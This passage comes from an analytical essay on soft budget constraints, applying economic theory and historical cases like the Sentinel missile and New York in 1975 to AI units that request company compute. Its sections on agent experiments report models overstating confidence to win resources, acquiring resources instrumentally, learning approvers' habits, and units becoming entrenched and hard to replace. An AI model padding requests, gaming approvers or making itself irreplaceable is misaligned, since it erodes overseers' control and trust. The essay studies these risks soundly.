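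The approver could refuse at first and pay only if the unit stops. He would then pay a day later, having lost $800,000 of uncovered work. On the same odds, this trial has an expected cost of $1.36 million, which is less than paying at once. But it works only where the damage shows within a day, the unit restarts promptly and nobody can make the trial look worse than it is. It would be reckless with a unit that checks hospital prescriptions. It is also a weak refusal, because the people who run the unit learn that a stoppage gets them the money.

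The approver could instead commission an audit. A perfect audit would let the approver refuse safely in the nine cases out of ten where the money isn't needed, saving $800,000 each time, so it is worth up to $720,000. But an auditor may overlook a genuine need, and the approver would then refuse and lose $27 million. If the audit costs $500,000, it is barely worth commissioning when it misses 8 percent of genuine needs. At 9 percent, the approver does better to pay every such request without an audit.

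Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, found similar jumps in a mathematical model where a worker decides how much of a task to hand to an AI and how hard to check the result. For any given amount of checking, each additional bit of the task handed over changes the worker's payoff by the same amount, so the best choice is to delegate everything or nothing. A tiny difference in the ability to spot errors can therefore switch a worker from one way of working to another. Workers who are poor at checking may rationally stop doing it, and their employer can end up worse off even when the AI makes tasks more likely to succeed. The model is about workers, but an approver who reads AI-written budget requests has the same reasons to stop checking, because it takes effort and catches only some of the errors.

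*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies an older distinction from economics between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information and the initiative. An AI system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even while managers still approve everything. Park takes this from existing theory and does not test it. The maintenance workers in Crozier's factory are a reasonable precedent, though, because their managers could hardly dispute a repair they didn't understand.

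In the trucking company, the two planners can cover some routes themselves, and they are also the only people who could tell the director that five versions of a route would be enough. If he lets them go, he loses his entire fallback and nearly all of his ability to judge the next request.

### Replaceable one at a time but not together

An approver can work out the consequences of refusing each AI unit in the company, find that any one of them could be replaced, and still depend on them as a group.

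Suppose the carrier divides its work among five AI units, each responsible for a region worth $400,000 a day. If one unit stops, the other four can take on most of its parcels, leaving 10 percent uncovered. Replacing it takes five days and costs $600,000 in switching. Refusal therefore costs $200,000 in uncovered work ($400,000 × 0.1 × 5) plus the switching cost, or $800,000 in total. The approver can credibly refuse any single unit's request for more than that. The separate figures for all five units add up to $4 million.

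But each unit's fallback consists mainly of the other four. If all five run on the same supplier's model and the supplier withdraws it, they all stop at once. Only the old routing program and the depot staff remain, so 40 percent of the work is uncovered. The engineers could have moved one unit in five days, but moving and testing all five takes them 30 days. The cost is $27 million again, nearly seven times the sum of the separate figures.

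The supplier can therefore obtain much more than any single unit could. It might announce a $10 million price increase and be fairly sure that the carrier will pay. The approver's list of five replaceable units would be accurate but would not help the carrier refuse.

An employer can replace one driver in a week but not every driver at once, so drivers who strike together can win concessions that one driver could not. This is Emerson's fourth way of balancing a relationship, in which the weaker parties form a coalition and deny the stronger one its alternatives. Drivers have to organize, agree on a demand and stay together, but AI units that share a model don't, because a single decision by the supplier affects them all.

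Owning the model would change the approver's options. Hart and Moore (1988), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, argue that the crucial difference between owning a firm and buying from it is what one can refuse. An owner can dismiss individual workers and keep the rest, while a customer can only stop dealing with the whole firm, including its people and assets. By the same reasoning, a carrier that ran its own model could replace an expensive data center or an unhelpful manager and keep the model. As a customer, it has to accept the supplier's terms or give up the model, hosting and technical support together.

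Park notes that companies rely on outside providers when building the same capability themselves would be slow or expensive. The same conditions make a provider hard to leave. Park describes three levels of control over a commercial AI system. The supplier sets the model's basic behavior in training, the company that buys it adjusts the instructions and workflow, and the employees who use it choose their questions. The company can't change what the supplier has fixed, however carefully it writes its instructions.

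To see how tight those limits are, Park gave AI systems 20 business decisions with two options each and checked whether a change of circumstances could reverse their recommendation. He compared versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after alignment training, in which a developer adjusts a model toward chosen values such as safety and honesty. The later version was substantially less able to change its recommendation, and leading commercial models were about as rigid or more so. These experiments tested advice, not prices or outages, so they can't show how often units that share a model would fail together. They do suggest that such units share some limits, and that a company could run into the same unwelcome limit in several departments at once.

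Replaceable units can also become indispensable together without a shared supplier. Even if the carrier's five units ran on five different models, each would be part of the fallback for the others. If all five ran out of compute on the 21st and each asked for $900,000, the approver could refuse any one of them at a cost of $800,000. The remaining four would then have no spare capacity, so refusing a second unit would cost more.

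## How expected funding changes what units request

A team that expects its approver to pay plans differently from one that expects a refusal, often long before it makes a request. Suppose the team behind the trucking company's scheduling unit could cut this month's compute bill by $40,000 by switching to a cheaper model. The switch would take two weeks of tedious work, which the team would give up $8,000 to avoid. If the team had to cover any overrun by cutting other projects it cares about, it would do the work. But if it thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the finance director will cover the overrun, it expects to bear only $4,000 of the $40,000, so it keeps the expensive model. At any chance above 80 percent, the team expects to bear less than $8,000 and skips the work.

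Prices have less effect for the same reason. If compute becomes 50 percent more expensive, a team with no prospect of rescue pays the whole increase and will probably test fewer versions of each route. A team with a 90 percent chance of rescue expects to pay a tenth of the increase, so it has about as much reason to economize as the first team would after a 5 percent increase.

Kornai thought this also explained why socialist firms asked for so much. A firm that expects a rescue can keep ordering steel after its own money runs out, so its demand for inputs can grow almost without limit. Deliveries then become unreliable, which gives managers a reason to hoard, and hoarding makes deliveries worse. A team hoards in the same way when it reserves servers in October because it expects a shortage in December, and leaves them idle until then.

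Whether units exaggerate their needs or hide them depends partly on what happens to the people who ask. In a model of failing banks by Aghion, Bolton and Fries, described by Maskin and Xu, a manager who would lose his job in a rescue hides his bad loans by rolling them over. If he can stay, he exaggerates how much money the bank needs. A company that never penalizes overruns should therefore expect inflated requests, while one that fires team leaders for them may not learn about a problem until the money is gone.

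People who expect a rescue may also keep quiet about bad news. In a model by Qian and Xu, which Maskin and Xu also describe, an innovator learns during the research stage that a project will be expensive, but the funder doesn't. Suppose research costs $2 million and development $5 million, and an expensive project needs another $6 million before it earns an expected $10 million. If the innovator speaks up after the research stage, the funder stops and loses $2 million. If he doesn't, the funder finds out after spending $7 million, pays the last $6 million because it brings in $10 million, and loses $3 million overall. The innovator keeps quiet because he benefits from finishing the project.

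Evidence from China fits these predictions, although it doesn't isolate the effect of expectation. Li and Liang (1998), in *Causes of the Soft Budget Constraint*, studied loss-making firms during the country's enterprise reforms. Nonproduction workers, investments with below-average returns and excessive bonuses all added significantly to the losses, but Li and Liang found no evidence that firms cut back on any of the three in response. Managers who count on a rescue would behave this way, but so would managers whom local officials had forbidden to lay anyone off. The results support political and insider-control explanations as well as the commitment theory.

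Large private companies seem to have similar trouble with their own divisions. *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* describes conglomerates' inability to impose needed funding cuts on their weakest divisions as a fundamental failing.

### Shortage for everyone else

When some units can spend freely, the others have to compete with them. Suppose the trucking company has a pool of 100 servers and charges its departments for using them. At $1,000 a month per server, departments with hard budgets want 90 servers, and they give up ten for every $250 increase in the price. AI units with soft budgets want 60 at any price, so at $1,000 the company is 50 servers short.

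The price has to rise to $2,250 for demand to match supply. The departments then cut back from 90 servers to 40, while the AI units keep all 60. Raising the price is the standard remedy for waste, but here it doesn't make the wasteful units cut back.

If the company instead keeps the price at $1,000 and fills two-thirds of every order, the departments get 60 servers and the AI units get 40. The departments are still short, but they have 20 more servers than they would at the higher price.

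Qian (1994), in *A Theory of Shortage in Socialist Economies*, used a related argument to explain why centralized economies kept prices so low that shops ran out of goods. Households and firms wanted some of the same goods, and sellers couldn't tell the two kinds of buyer apart. If prices were high enough to clear the market, managers would start too many bad projects, knowing the state bank would refinance them, and these projects would crowd out household consumption. A shortage discourages bad projects because a second loan is useless to a manager who can't find anything to buy with it. Households dislike the shortage too, but they may be better off than if they had to compete with the bad projects.

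The deterrent works by lowering a team's chance of finishing its project. If teams submit poor projects only when they have a better than one-in-four chance of finishing, a director who pays for a rescue one time in three will attract them. But if the money buys the necessary servers only two times in three, the chance of finishing falls to about 22 percent, and submitting a poor project is no longer worthwhile.

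Shortage is a crude deterrent because it also delays good projects. A company has better options than Qian's sellers had, since its computer system records who makes each request and can reserve servers for the departments. But the company can't as easily tell which teams have good projects and which have poor ones, and both kinds of team may be waiting in the same queue.

The number of other units in trouble can also affect a team's plans. Maskin and Xu describe a model by Perotti in which firms expect the government to step in rather than allow mass insolvency. Once enough firms are insolvent, even those that could have reformed choose not to, betting on a collective bailout. An AI team that sees four others overspend might, in the third week of the month, reason the same way.

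### How managers make themselves hard to replace

So far the units have based their spending on how much the approver depends on them, but they can also increase that dependence. In *Management Entrenchment*, Shleifer and Vishny (1989) argue that managers put their company's money into things only they can run well, because this makes them expensive to replace. Their examples include a secretary who designs a filing system nobody else can figure out and a plant manager who is always in the middle of a project only he can complete.

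In their model, the manager invests first and negotiates his compensation afterwards. His compensation, which includes salary, perks and freedom to run the company as he likes, rises with the gap between what the company earns under him and what it would earn under the best available replacement. Suppose a railroad's chief executive can invest $10 million, $20 million or $30 million in the tracks, that a replacement would earn only 80 percent as much from the same investment, and that he can bargain for half the difference. The figures below are in millions of dollars.

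| Invested | Earnings under him | Earnings under a replacement | Earnings under him minus investment | His compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 24 | 20 | 3 |
| 20 | 45 | 36 | 25 | 4.5 |
| 30 | 50 | 40 | 20 | 5 |

The company would do best if he invested $20 million, but he invests $30 million, which raises his compensation by half a million dollars and leaves the shareholders $5.5 million worse off. When the board later reviews his position, the investment is a sunk cost. The board sensibly keeps him, because the company would earn $50 million with him and $40 million without him. He would stop at $20 million only if he owned more than about 9 percent of the company, because his shares would then lose more than he gained in compensation.

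The investment must also be hard to reverse. Hiring extra staff won't protect a manager, because his successor can dismiss them. A specialized plant that the company could sell only at a large loss protects him much better.

Earlier economists expected people to invest too little in a relationship, because an investor can be exploited once the money is committed. Shleifer and Vishny's managers invest too much because they are spending other people's money. The people who build an AI unit with company money are in the same position. They can write its instructions in a private shorthand, connect it to six more systems and leave the connections undocumented. A board may notice that the company has become more dependent on a manager even while it is unsure whether the investment was a good one, and an approver could watch for growing dependence on an AI unit in the same way.

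A unit can become just as hard to replace without anyone planning it. Over two years the scheduling unit saves thousands of notes about building sites, and its agents write small programs to handle faults in the warehouse software. Dock workers get used to its messages, and the planners who remember the old procedure leave. Each change may save time when it happens, but together they make the unit take longer to replace.

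The cost of a refusal can grow quickly this way, even if nobody tries to entrench anything. The parcel carrier loses $800,000 for each day its unit is out, so if accumulated notes and code add one day a month to the replacement time, the cost of refusal rises by $800,000 a month. After 25 months, the replacement time has gone from five days to 30, and the cost from $7 million to $27 million.

The approver loses the same amount whether a team became irreplaceable on purpose or through neglect, but he may be able to tell which by asking for documentation. A team that never got round to writing things down has no strong reason to object, while one that wants to be irreplaceable will keep finding more urgent work. Neglect doesn't require the unit to want anything, so an AI unit can become irreplaceable this way whatever one thinks about the motives of AI systems.

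### What could stand in for a career

The managers in Kornai's account wanted to keep their jobs, and those in Shleifer and Vishny's wanted better pay. An AI agent has no salary and may have no wish to survive, but the employees who run it have careers, so the argument so far could apply to them even if the agent were passive. An agent that plans its own spending might also respond to expected rescue for at least three other reasons.

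The simplest reason for an AI unit to want more resources is that they help with its task. If the scheduling agent's only instruction is to minimize late deliveries, testing forty versions of a route is better than testing five whenever it prevents even one more delay. How much compute the agent uses early in the month then depends on whether it expects a refill. If it expects the cap to be final, it does best to save compute, because running out by the 21st would leave ten days without routes. If it expects a refill, it does best to test forty versions from the start. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that an agent doesn't have to care about its own existence to reason this way. It only has to recognize that it can't achieve its goal without resources.

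*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar situation with five agents that handle images, text, video, code and voice on one server. Each agent does its own task better by requesting more compute, so it can ask for too much without any private motive. If total demand passes a threshold, the server cuts every agent's allocation.

An agent could also learn from past approvals without reasoning about the approver. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built a text game in which an agent can either earn a reward on its own question or pay for a query that reveals a hidden danger in another agent's case. Between rounds, an optimization program let models review their past games and scores and rewrite their own instructions. One model, Muse Spark 1.1, went from querying in 51.1 percent of decisions to 0.3 percent, while the team's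 success rate rose from 22.2 percent to 100 percent. The model had learned that the option that looked most valuable was always the dangerous one, a pattern the game's instructions never mentioned. Success fell to 12.5 percent when Malenfant removed the pattern and to zero when he reversed it.

An approver's habits are also a pattern that a system could learn. If the finance director tends to approve requests that mention idle trucks and arrive after the 20th, a system that adjusts its instructions to get better results might start making such requests. Malenfant didn't test anything like this, and real budget requests are far less frequent than rounds of a game, so learning could be slow. But an agent that can read the company's old emails might learn the pattern from reading them once.

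The remaining possibility is that requests grow without any agent learning to ask for more. Ye and Tan (2026) observe in *Agent Contracts* that people usually create language-model agents for a single task and then discard them, so punishing an agent for overspending achieves little. The configuration, meaning the model, its instructions, its stored notes and its usual budget, outlasts the agent. Suppose a company starts with equal numbers of agents in two configurations, one that asks for more than it needs and one that doesn't. Extra resources make the first look slightly better in quarterly reviews, so managers increase its number of copies by 20 percent a quarter and keep the other's constant. After two years, 81 percent of the company's agents use the configuration that asks for too much.

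If the managers selected which configuration to copy by results per dollar, the frugal one would spread instead. But a company that has just paid for a rescue is likely to judge the unit by whether the trucks left on time.

### What agents do with budgets in experiments

Researchers have begun to test how language-model agents handle costs, rewards and shared resources. Their experiments cover some of the steps by which expected funding leads to overspending.

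Some models do respond to private payoffs much as economic theory predicts. In another version of his game, Malenfant varied the cost of a query and the agent's share of the team's reward, which was worth 1 in total. An agent that queried gave up 0.35 of its own reward. If the query cost 0.10, a self-interested agent should query only when its share was above 0.45, although the team always gained from the query. Each model made 3,015 decisions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol started querying almost exactly where the theory predicts, with an average error of 0.013. It never queried just below the threshold and always did just above it.

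Other models didn't follow their private payoffs so closely. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 queried in 97.9 percent of the cases where querying lowered its own payoff, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46.3 percent, although tests showed that both understood the payoffs perfectly. In their explanations, they sometimes acknowledged the loss and prioritized protecting the other agent. Whether an agent will make an effort for someone else's benefit therefore depends on the model, so an approver can't assume that it will be either thrifty or selfish.

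The closest evidence of padding comes from *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which ran experiments where agents' reports of their own confidence affected how the system allocated resources among them. When allocation depended strongly on the reports, agents systematically overstated their confidence. The distortion shrank substantially under scoring rules designed to reward honest reports, once the agents had help calculating what each report would earn them. The guarantees for the paper's new scoring rule assume that agents consider only the current round and don't collude, but a unit that returns every month for more compute might well look further ahead.

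Models, however, tend to underestimate what they need when nothing depends on their estimate. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five leading models in *BAGEN* on puzzles, information searches, software repairs and managing a simulated warehouse. They recorded each run without a budget limit, then replayed it and asked the model at every step how much more it would need, or whether the task had become impossible. Underestimates outnumbered overestimates in all 20 combinations of model and task.

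Underestimating a job is the opposite of padding a request, but it may be worse for the approver. An agent that honestly underestimates a job will get its first payment easily, then ask for more when the work is half-finished and refusing is hardest. In runs that eventually failed, models still rated success as more than 70 percent likely after using 60 percent of the budget, and they warned of failure only in the last fifth. These models seem not to recognize bad news in time, unlike Qian and Xu's innovator, who hides it. Stopping as soon as a model declared a task impossible saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) in failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

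Agents also overspend for reasons unrelated to incentives. Ye and Tan cite research in which models often exceeded tight token budgets despite instructions to respect them. They also report that, in late 2025, two agents in a research system got stuck asking each other for clarification and ran for eleven days before anyone noticed, at a cost of $47,000. The system had no budget limit, so the agents could not have expected to be rescued for exceeding one. Models also have difficulty dividing a budget among several tasks. *$R^3$-Bench* (2026) tested six leading models on sets of problems that drew on a single budget, and neither a larger budget nor access to tools reliably fixed their poor allocation.

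None of these experiments directly tests expected rescue, because none gave agents a reason to think that somebody would cover an overrun. They show that some agents respond to private payoffs and that some overstate their case to win resources. A direct test would give two groups of agents the same tasks and the same cap, cover the overruns of only one group for several rounds, and compare how much each group spends and requests. Until someone runs that test, the claim that AI agents exploit soft budgets is a reasonable prediction based on how people behave and on limited evidence about models.

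### Whether running out of money would discipline an AI agent

Arbel and colleagues draw a much more hopeful conclusion from AI agents' dependence on resources. They mainly ask how the law can hold AI agents to account, and propose a new kind of company, the A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. An A-corp would have its own money and compute, and courts could take these away if it caused harm.

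They expect two forces to discipline such a company. Its AI managers can't achieve anything without resources, so they have a strong incentive to spend carefully, check the agents working under them and avoid lawsuits. A-corps that waste their resources will run out of money and compute and "die", leaving the better-run ones. If this is right, an AI unit with its own account should be thriftier than a human department, because overspending can leave the unit without the compute it needs to think, which doesn't happen to human staff.

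The argument depends on nobody refilling an empty account. A unit that will need resources later has a reason to save them only if saving is the best way to have them then. If asking works as well and takes less effort, the unit has a reason to ask instead. Hungary's state firms also had their own accounts and were told to earn a profit, but they seldom closed, because the state kept refilling the accounts.

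An A-corp's human owners could normally lose no more than they had put in. This limits what they have to pay but doesn't stop them from choosing to pay more. Suppose the parcel carrier turned its sorting unit into an A-corp with $5 million in its account. If the money ran out and the A-corp needed another $2 million to continue, the carrier would provide it rather than lose $27 million because parcels stopped moving.

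The tasks that Arbel and colleagues mention include running a vending machine and managing a warehouse's inventory. The vending machine's owner can let it go bankrupt and lose only a few snacks. But they note that if the A-corp managing the inventory runs out of resources, the warehouse has no more goods to ship and the AIs have no compute to run on. That gives the AI managers a reason to be careful, but also gives an owner with customers waiting a reason to send more money.

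## What happened when governments and funders tried to refuse

An approver who expects to give in to a request can make refusal the default. The United States does this with major weapons programs. Under the Nunn–McCurdy Act of 1982, the Pentagon must tell Congress when a program's unit cost rises well above its estimate. Since 2009, the Secretary of Defense has also had to terminate the programs with the worst overruns, unless the Secretary certifies in writing that they should continue.

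The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) lists the thresholds. A "significant" breach is a rise of 15 percent over the current estimate or 30 percent over the original one, and the Pentagon only has to report it. A "critical" breach is a rise of 25 percent over the current estimate or 50 percent over the original, and it ends the program by default.

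To save a program after a critical breach, the Pentagon has to certify five things, which GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011) lists (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, is Congress's auditor):

- The program is essential to national security.
- No alternative would do an acceptable job at less cost.
- The new cost estimates are reasonable.
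- The program matters more than the programs that will lose money to pay for it.
- Its managers can keep costs under control from now on.

None of these requires judging whether the program would have been worth starting at the new price. They resemble the question the finance director faced when the half-built purchasing system needed another $10 million, and he had good reason to pay. The law doesn't reduce the cost of stopping, but it does make paying more awkward. An official has to sign the certificate and report which other programs will lose money, and the Pentagon must withdraw the program's latest approval, restructure the program and approve it again.

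### How many programs the law ended

*The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, a Congressional Research Service report, counts 24 critical breaches from 2007 to 2015. It names three programs that the Pentagon terminated after a critical breach in those years: an armed reconnaissance helicopter, the VH-71 presidential helicopter and a set of radios for ground vehicles.

GAO found 39 critical breaches in an earlier period, 1997 to 2009. The two periods overlap, so some breaches appear in both counts. The Pentagon declined to recertify only two programs, the same reconnaissance helicopter and a Navy missile defense system that it canceled in 2001. At least five other programs ended after a breach, but GAO couldn't tell whether the breach was the reason. The VH-71 is one of those five, so even the figure of three in 24 may overstate the law's effect.

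A program that reached a critical breach therefore had about a seven-in-eight chance of surviving. In the earlier purchasing system example, any chance of survival above one in four was enough to attract poor projects.

A low termination rate could also mean that the threat works. If every program manager believed it, they would all control their costs and the Pentagon would never have to terminate a program. Breaches did fall, from an average of 5.7 a year between 1997 and 2009 to 2.4 a year in the decade from 2012. But much of the earlier total comes from 2005 and 2006, when Congress began to count rises over the original estimate and many old overruns became breaches at once. Without those two years, the earlier average is 4.3. According to the Congressional Research Service, few analysts credit the law for the decline, and other possible causes include tighter budgets, better cost estimates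 and fewer new programs.

The counts also include some programs that hadn't overspent. The Pentagon once cut an order for small guided bombs from 24,000 to 12,600 because it needed fewer of them. The price of each additional bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000, but the fixed costs were spread over about half as many bombs, so the unit cost rose by 17 percent and the program breached the threshold. A breach like this isn't a good reason to end a program. Managers can also adjust an order to stay under the threshold. The Marine Corps reportedly cut a planned purchase of attack helicopters from 105 to 58 to avoid a critical breach.

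I think timing weakens the law more than either problem does. Of the 37 breaches of both kinds between 2007 and 2015, 20 came after production had begun, when the Pentagon had already paid for most of the development. Gary Payton, an Air Force official who oversaw space programs, said in 2006 that a low estimate leads to a low budget, contractors bid below the budget, and the real cost comes out five to ten years later. Up to 255 days can then pass between a manager's first firm suspicion of a critical breach and the certification.

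### The Sentinel missile

Sentinel is a nuclear missile that Northrop Grumman is developing for the Air Force to replace the Minuteman III, which has stood in silos for about 50 years. The Pentagon approved full development in September 2020. Losey (2026), in *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*, puts the original cost estimate at about $77.7 billion. By January 2024 the projected cost had risen to about $160 billion, and the Air Force notified Congress of a critical cost breach.

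In July 2024 William LaPlante, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, certified that Sentinel met all five criteria. The Pentagon estimated that a modified version would cost $140.9 billion, 81 percent more than the 2020 estimate. LaPlante withdrew the 2020 approval and told the Air Force to restructure the program.

The old missiles could have done the job for some years. In *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026), GAO reports that the Air Force may have to run the Minuteman III through 2050, 14 years longer than planned. So a refusal in 2024 would not have left an immediate gap, unlike a refusal at the trucking company, where most trucks would have no route the next morning. But this fallback gets worse with age. Test flights use up parts, and the Pentagon argued that there was little or no margin between the end of the old systems'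 useful life and the arrival of new ones. Starting again would also be slow, since major programs take more than 12 years on average to deliver their first capability, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026).

The amount of damage a refusal would have done is a matter of military judgment. The Pentagon considers land-based missiles essential to deterring a nuclear attack and reassuring allies, but someone who thinks submarines and bombers are enough would expect much less damage. Outsiders can't easily check LaPlante's reasoning because, according to Arms Control Today's *Overbudget ICBM Program Survives Review*, the Pentagon published no report on its six-month review. The $140.9 billion figure excludes the warhead, which may cost another $15.9 billion.

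The threat of termination did force the Air Force to reopen a design that wasn't working. Much of the overrun came from the plan to reuse the old silos, and in spring 2025 the Air Force decided that digging new ones would be more effective. It now plans 450 of them. According to Hadley (2026), in *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*, up to 120 may be on land the Air Force doesn't yet own, and it has begun a new environmental review.

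No one knows yet whether any of this saves money. Defense One's *Cost estimate for new Sentinel ICBM plan won't arrive until year's end* (2026) reported that officials said in February 2026 that a new cost estimate would take until the end of the year. The figures still weren't ready in September. *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says* (Wolfe, 2026) reported on December 5 that renewed approval for full development was close. The Pentagon had not yet given that approval, almost 29 months after the certification.

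### A cancellation ten years after the breach

The Pentagon kept another program going, much as it did with Sentinel, but later canceled it. In 2010 Raytheon won a contract to build OCX, a new ground control system for the GPS satellites. The system was due in 2016, but that year the program breached the Nunn–McCurdy limits on cost growth (DefenseScoop, 2026). The program survived, and the Space Force accepted the system in July 2025. Tests with the rest of the GPS network then revealed serious problems, and the Pentagon canceled the program in April 2026, when it had cost about $6.27 billion.

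Refusing had become much easier over those ten years. OCX was so late that the Space Force had kept improving the old control system, which it had meant to retire, and this gave it a fallback it hadn't planned. In *USSF terminates program for the Global Positioning System Next Generation Operational Control* (2026), the U.S. Space Force says it compared the work remaining on OCX with what the current system could do, and concluded that more money for OCX was no longer the best option.

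The tests also lowered the value of finishing OCX, so the better fallback only partly explains the refusal. Even a very good fallback might not have ended a program that worked. The refusal saved only what OCX would have cost after April 2026. An approver who had deliberately upgraded the old system in 2016 might have been able to refuse several years earlier, before another few billion dollars were spent.

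### What expected rescue did to Swedish debt

The weapons record shows what approvers did when a program overspent, but not how much of the overspending happened because managers expected them to pay. To estimate that, a researcher needs many similar organizations that face the same approver but have different chances of rescue. Pettersson-Lidbom (2010), in *Dynamic Commitment and the Soft Budget Constraint*, studied such a group, Sweden's municipalities.

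Swedish municipalities run schools, child care and care for the elderly, and they can set their own income tax rate and borrow. For nearly two decades, until the early 1990s, the central government gave extra grants at its discretion to municipalities in financial trouble. A municipality can't go bankrupt, and the state could hardly let its schools close, so councils had good reason to expect help.

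Nobody had recorded what the councils expected, so Pettersson-Lidbom inferred it from the grants the government actually made, assuming that councils could judge their chances of getting one reasonably well. He estimated that moving from a hard budget constraint to a soft one raised a municipality's debt by more than 20 percent on average.

A Swedish council that would owe 100 million kronor if it were sure of no rescue would owe more than 120 million if it were sure of one. If the effect is proportional to the chance of rescue, which is a simplification, raising that chance from 30 to 60 percent would add about 6 million kronor to the council's debt. That is enough to matter to a finance minister, but far from the unlimited demand that Kornai saw in socialist firms. Having to answer to voters who paid local taxes probably helped restrain Swedish councils.

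The weak point is inferring from grants that councils expected to be rescued. Suppose a town's main factory closes. Its tax revenue falls, it borrows to keep its schools open, and the government sends it a grant. Debt and grants rise together even if the council never counted on a grant. Comparing each town with itself over time removes the effect of permanent differences between rich and poor towns, but not the effect of the factory closure. A statistical correction needs something that affects a council's borrowing only by changing its chance of rescue, and it is hard to be sure that such a thing exists.

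Some of the extra debt may have paid for a school that the town needed. The estimate covers only borrowing, so it is little help in judging whether the children were better off.

### What happened to firms after governments cut them off

When communism ended in Eastern Europe, governments cut subsidies to thousands of state firms within a few years. *Enterprise Restructuring in Transition* (Djankov and Murrell, 2002) reviewed 31 studies on the effect of harder budgets. On balance, firms under harder budgets did more to cut costs, drop unprofitable products and raise productivity.

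Averaging the 31 studies doesn't remove any flaw they share. Carlin, Fries and colleagues (2001), in *Competition and Enterprise Performance in Transition Economies*, criticized research of this kind because it has trouble separating cause from effect. Subsidies tend to go to firms that are already doing badly, so poor results at subsidized firms may only reflect which firms the government chose to subsidize.

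In a hypothetical example, a ministry supports 100 firms, of which only 50 could survive alone. It cuts off those 50 because they can manage without support, and keeps paying the weak ones. Three years later, the strong firms have higher productivity. A researcher who doesn't know how the ministry chose will attribute the gain to the harder budgets, although the strong firms might have improved just as much with the subsidy.

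The theory predicts this too. Approvers refuse where refusing does them little harm, so the refusals that researchers can observe are mostly the easy ones. The good results of those refusals don't show what would happen if an approver refused a unit that he depends on.

Payments also don't reliably show what firms expect, since a firm that has received nothing for three years may still expect a rescue.

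I still think harder budgets probably helped on average. The prediction comes from a simple incentive, the Swedish estimate is in the same direction, and it would be odd if thousands of managers had ignored the loss of their main source of rescue. But I wouldn't use the review to estimate how much harder budgets helped.

### State debts in the 1840s

Famous cases make refusals look rarer and more dangerous than they are, because people remember rescues and disasters. When a ministry turns down an agency's request and the agency cancels some travel, few people write about it. The three episodes below show how a refusal worked or failed, but they can't show how often either happens.

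In the 1830s, American states borrowed heavily to build canals and railroads and set up banks. A financial panic in 1837 and a longer slump after 1839 cut their revenue, and by 1843 eight states and the territory of Florida had stopped paying their creditors. Lenders had some reason to expect a federal rescue, because the federal government had taken over the states' Revolutionary War debts in 1790. Members of Congress proposed doing the same for the new debts, which totaled roughly $200 million, but Congress declined.

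For a while, the states could easily do without the work that the loans had paid for. No boats were using the half-dug canals yet, so leaving them unfinished for another five years disrupted nobody's business. The states' courts and legislatures kept running on current taxes. Most of the direct loss fell on bondholders, many of whom lived in Britain and the Netherlands and couldn't vote in American elections.

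Some of the damage reached the federal government. In 1842 the Treasury tried to borrow in Europe and failed, although it had not defaulted on anything. European lenders evidently made little distinction between the federal government and states such as Pennsylvania. Congress's refusal therefore hurt the federal government, but the government was small and at peace, so it could bear the harm.

Congress held to its refusal. Most of the states raised taxes and resumed payment within several years, though Mississippi and Florida repudiated bonds and never paid them. Over the next decade or so, many states also wrote borrowing limits into their constitutions. These limits look like an effect of the hard budget constraint, since states that couldn't expect a rescue found ways to protect themselves. But voters who were paying higher taxes for unfinished canals had their own reasons to want limits,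 regardless of what Congress did.

Unlike most approvers, the federal government could also refuse to rescue the states without losing anything it used every day.

### New York City in 1975

By the spring of 1975, New York City had borrowed so much to cover its running costs that banks would no longer sell its notes. The state set up one body to borrow on the city's behalf and another to supervise its budget, but the city kept running short of money. On October 29 President Gerald Ford announced that he would veto any bill to bail the city out before it defaulted. The *Daily News* ran the headline "Ford to City: Drop Dead" the next day.

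Ford recognized that nobody could take over the city's police, hospitals and schools. In his speech, he proposed changing the bankruptcy law to let a court rearrange the city's debts, and promised that the federal government would work with the court to keep essential services going. He tried to separate the work from the debt, so that services would continue even if the creditors were not paid.

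But the damage could also spread through the city's debt. Banks in many parts of the country held the city's notes. New York State had lent the city money and might itself become unable to borrow, and other cities worried that investors would avoid them too. Ford's plan for the fire engines did not address these risks.

President Ford's refusal to bail out New York City lasted four weeks. On November 26, 1975, he asked Congress for federal loans to the city, and in December he signed a law allowing up to $2.3 billion a year in short-term credit until mid-1978. The city had to repay each loan within its financial year and pay an interest rate one percentage point above the Treasury's own.

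In the four weeks between Ford's speech and his approval of federal loans, the state raised taxes in the city and suspended repayment of some short-term notes, so the creditors bore part of the loss. The city workers' pension funds agreed to buy more of its bonds. Each of these groups would have preferred Washington to pay, and had little reason to offer anything while it thought that Washington would. Some of the reforms had begun before the speech, and fear of default would have pushed the parties towards a deal even if Ford had kept quiet. Still, the loans he approved were smaller, shorter and more expensive than a plain rescue in October would have been.

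A refusal can therefore be worth making even if it doesn't last, provided the other side has something to give up. Washington could wait for concessions from taxpayers, creditors and unions. The scheduling unit has no pension fund to offer, and if the finance director refuses it on the 21st, four weeks of idle trucks would cost the trucking company far more than the $40,000 in dispute.

New York also asked for help again in 1978, when the loans were about to end, and Congress agreed to guarantee up to $1.65 billion of the city's bonds. The 1975 rescue had led to another request, though by then the city had cut jobs and accepted outside supervision, so it was not simply repeating its old behavior.

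### Lehman Brothers and AIG

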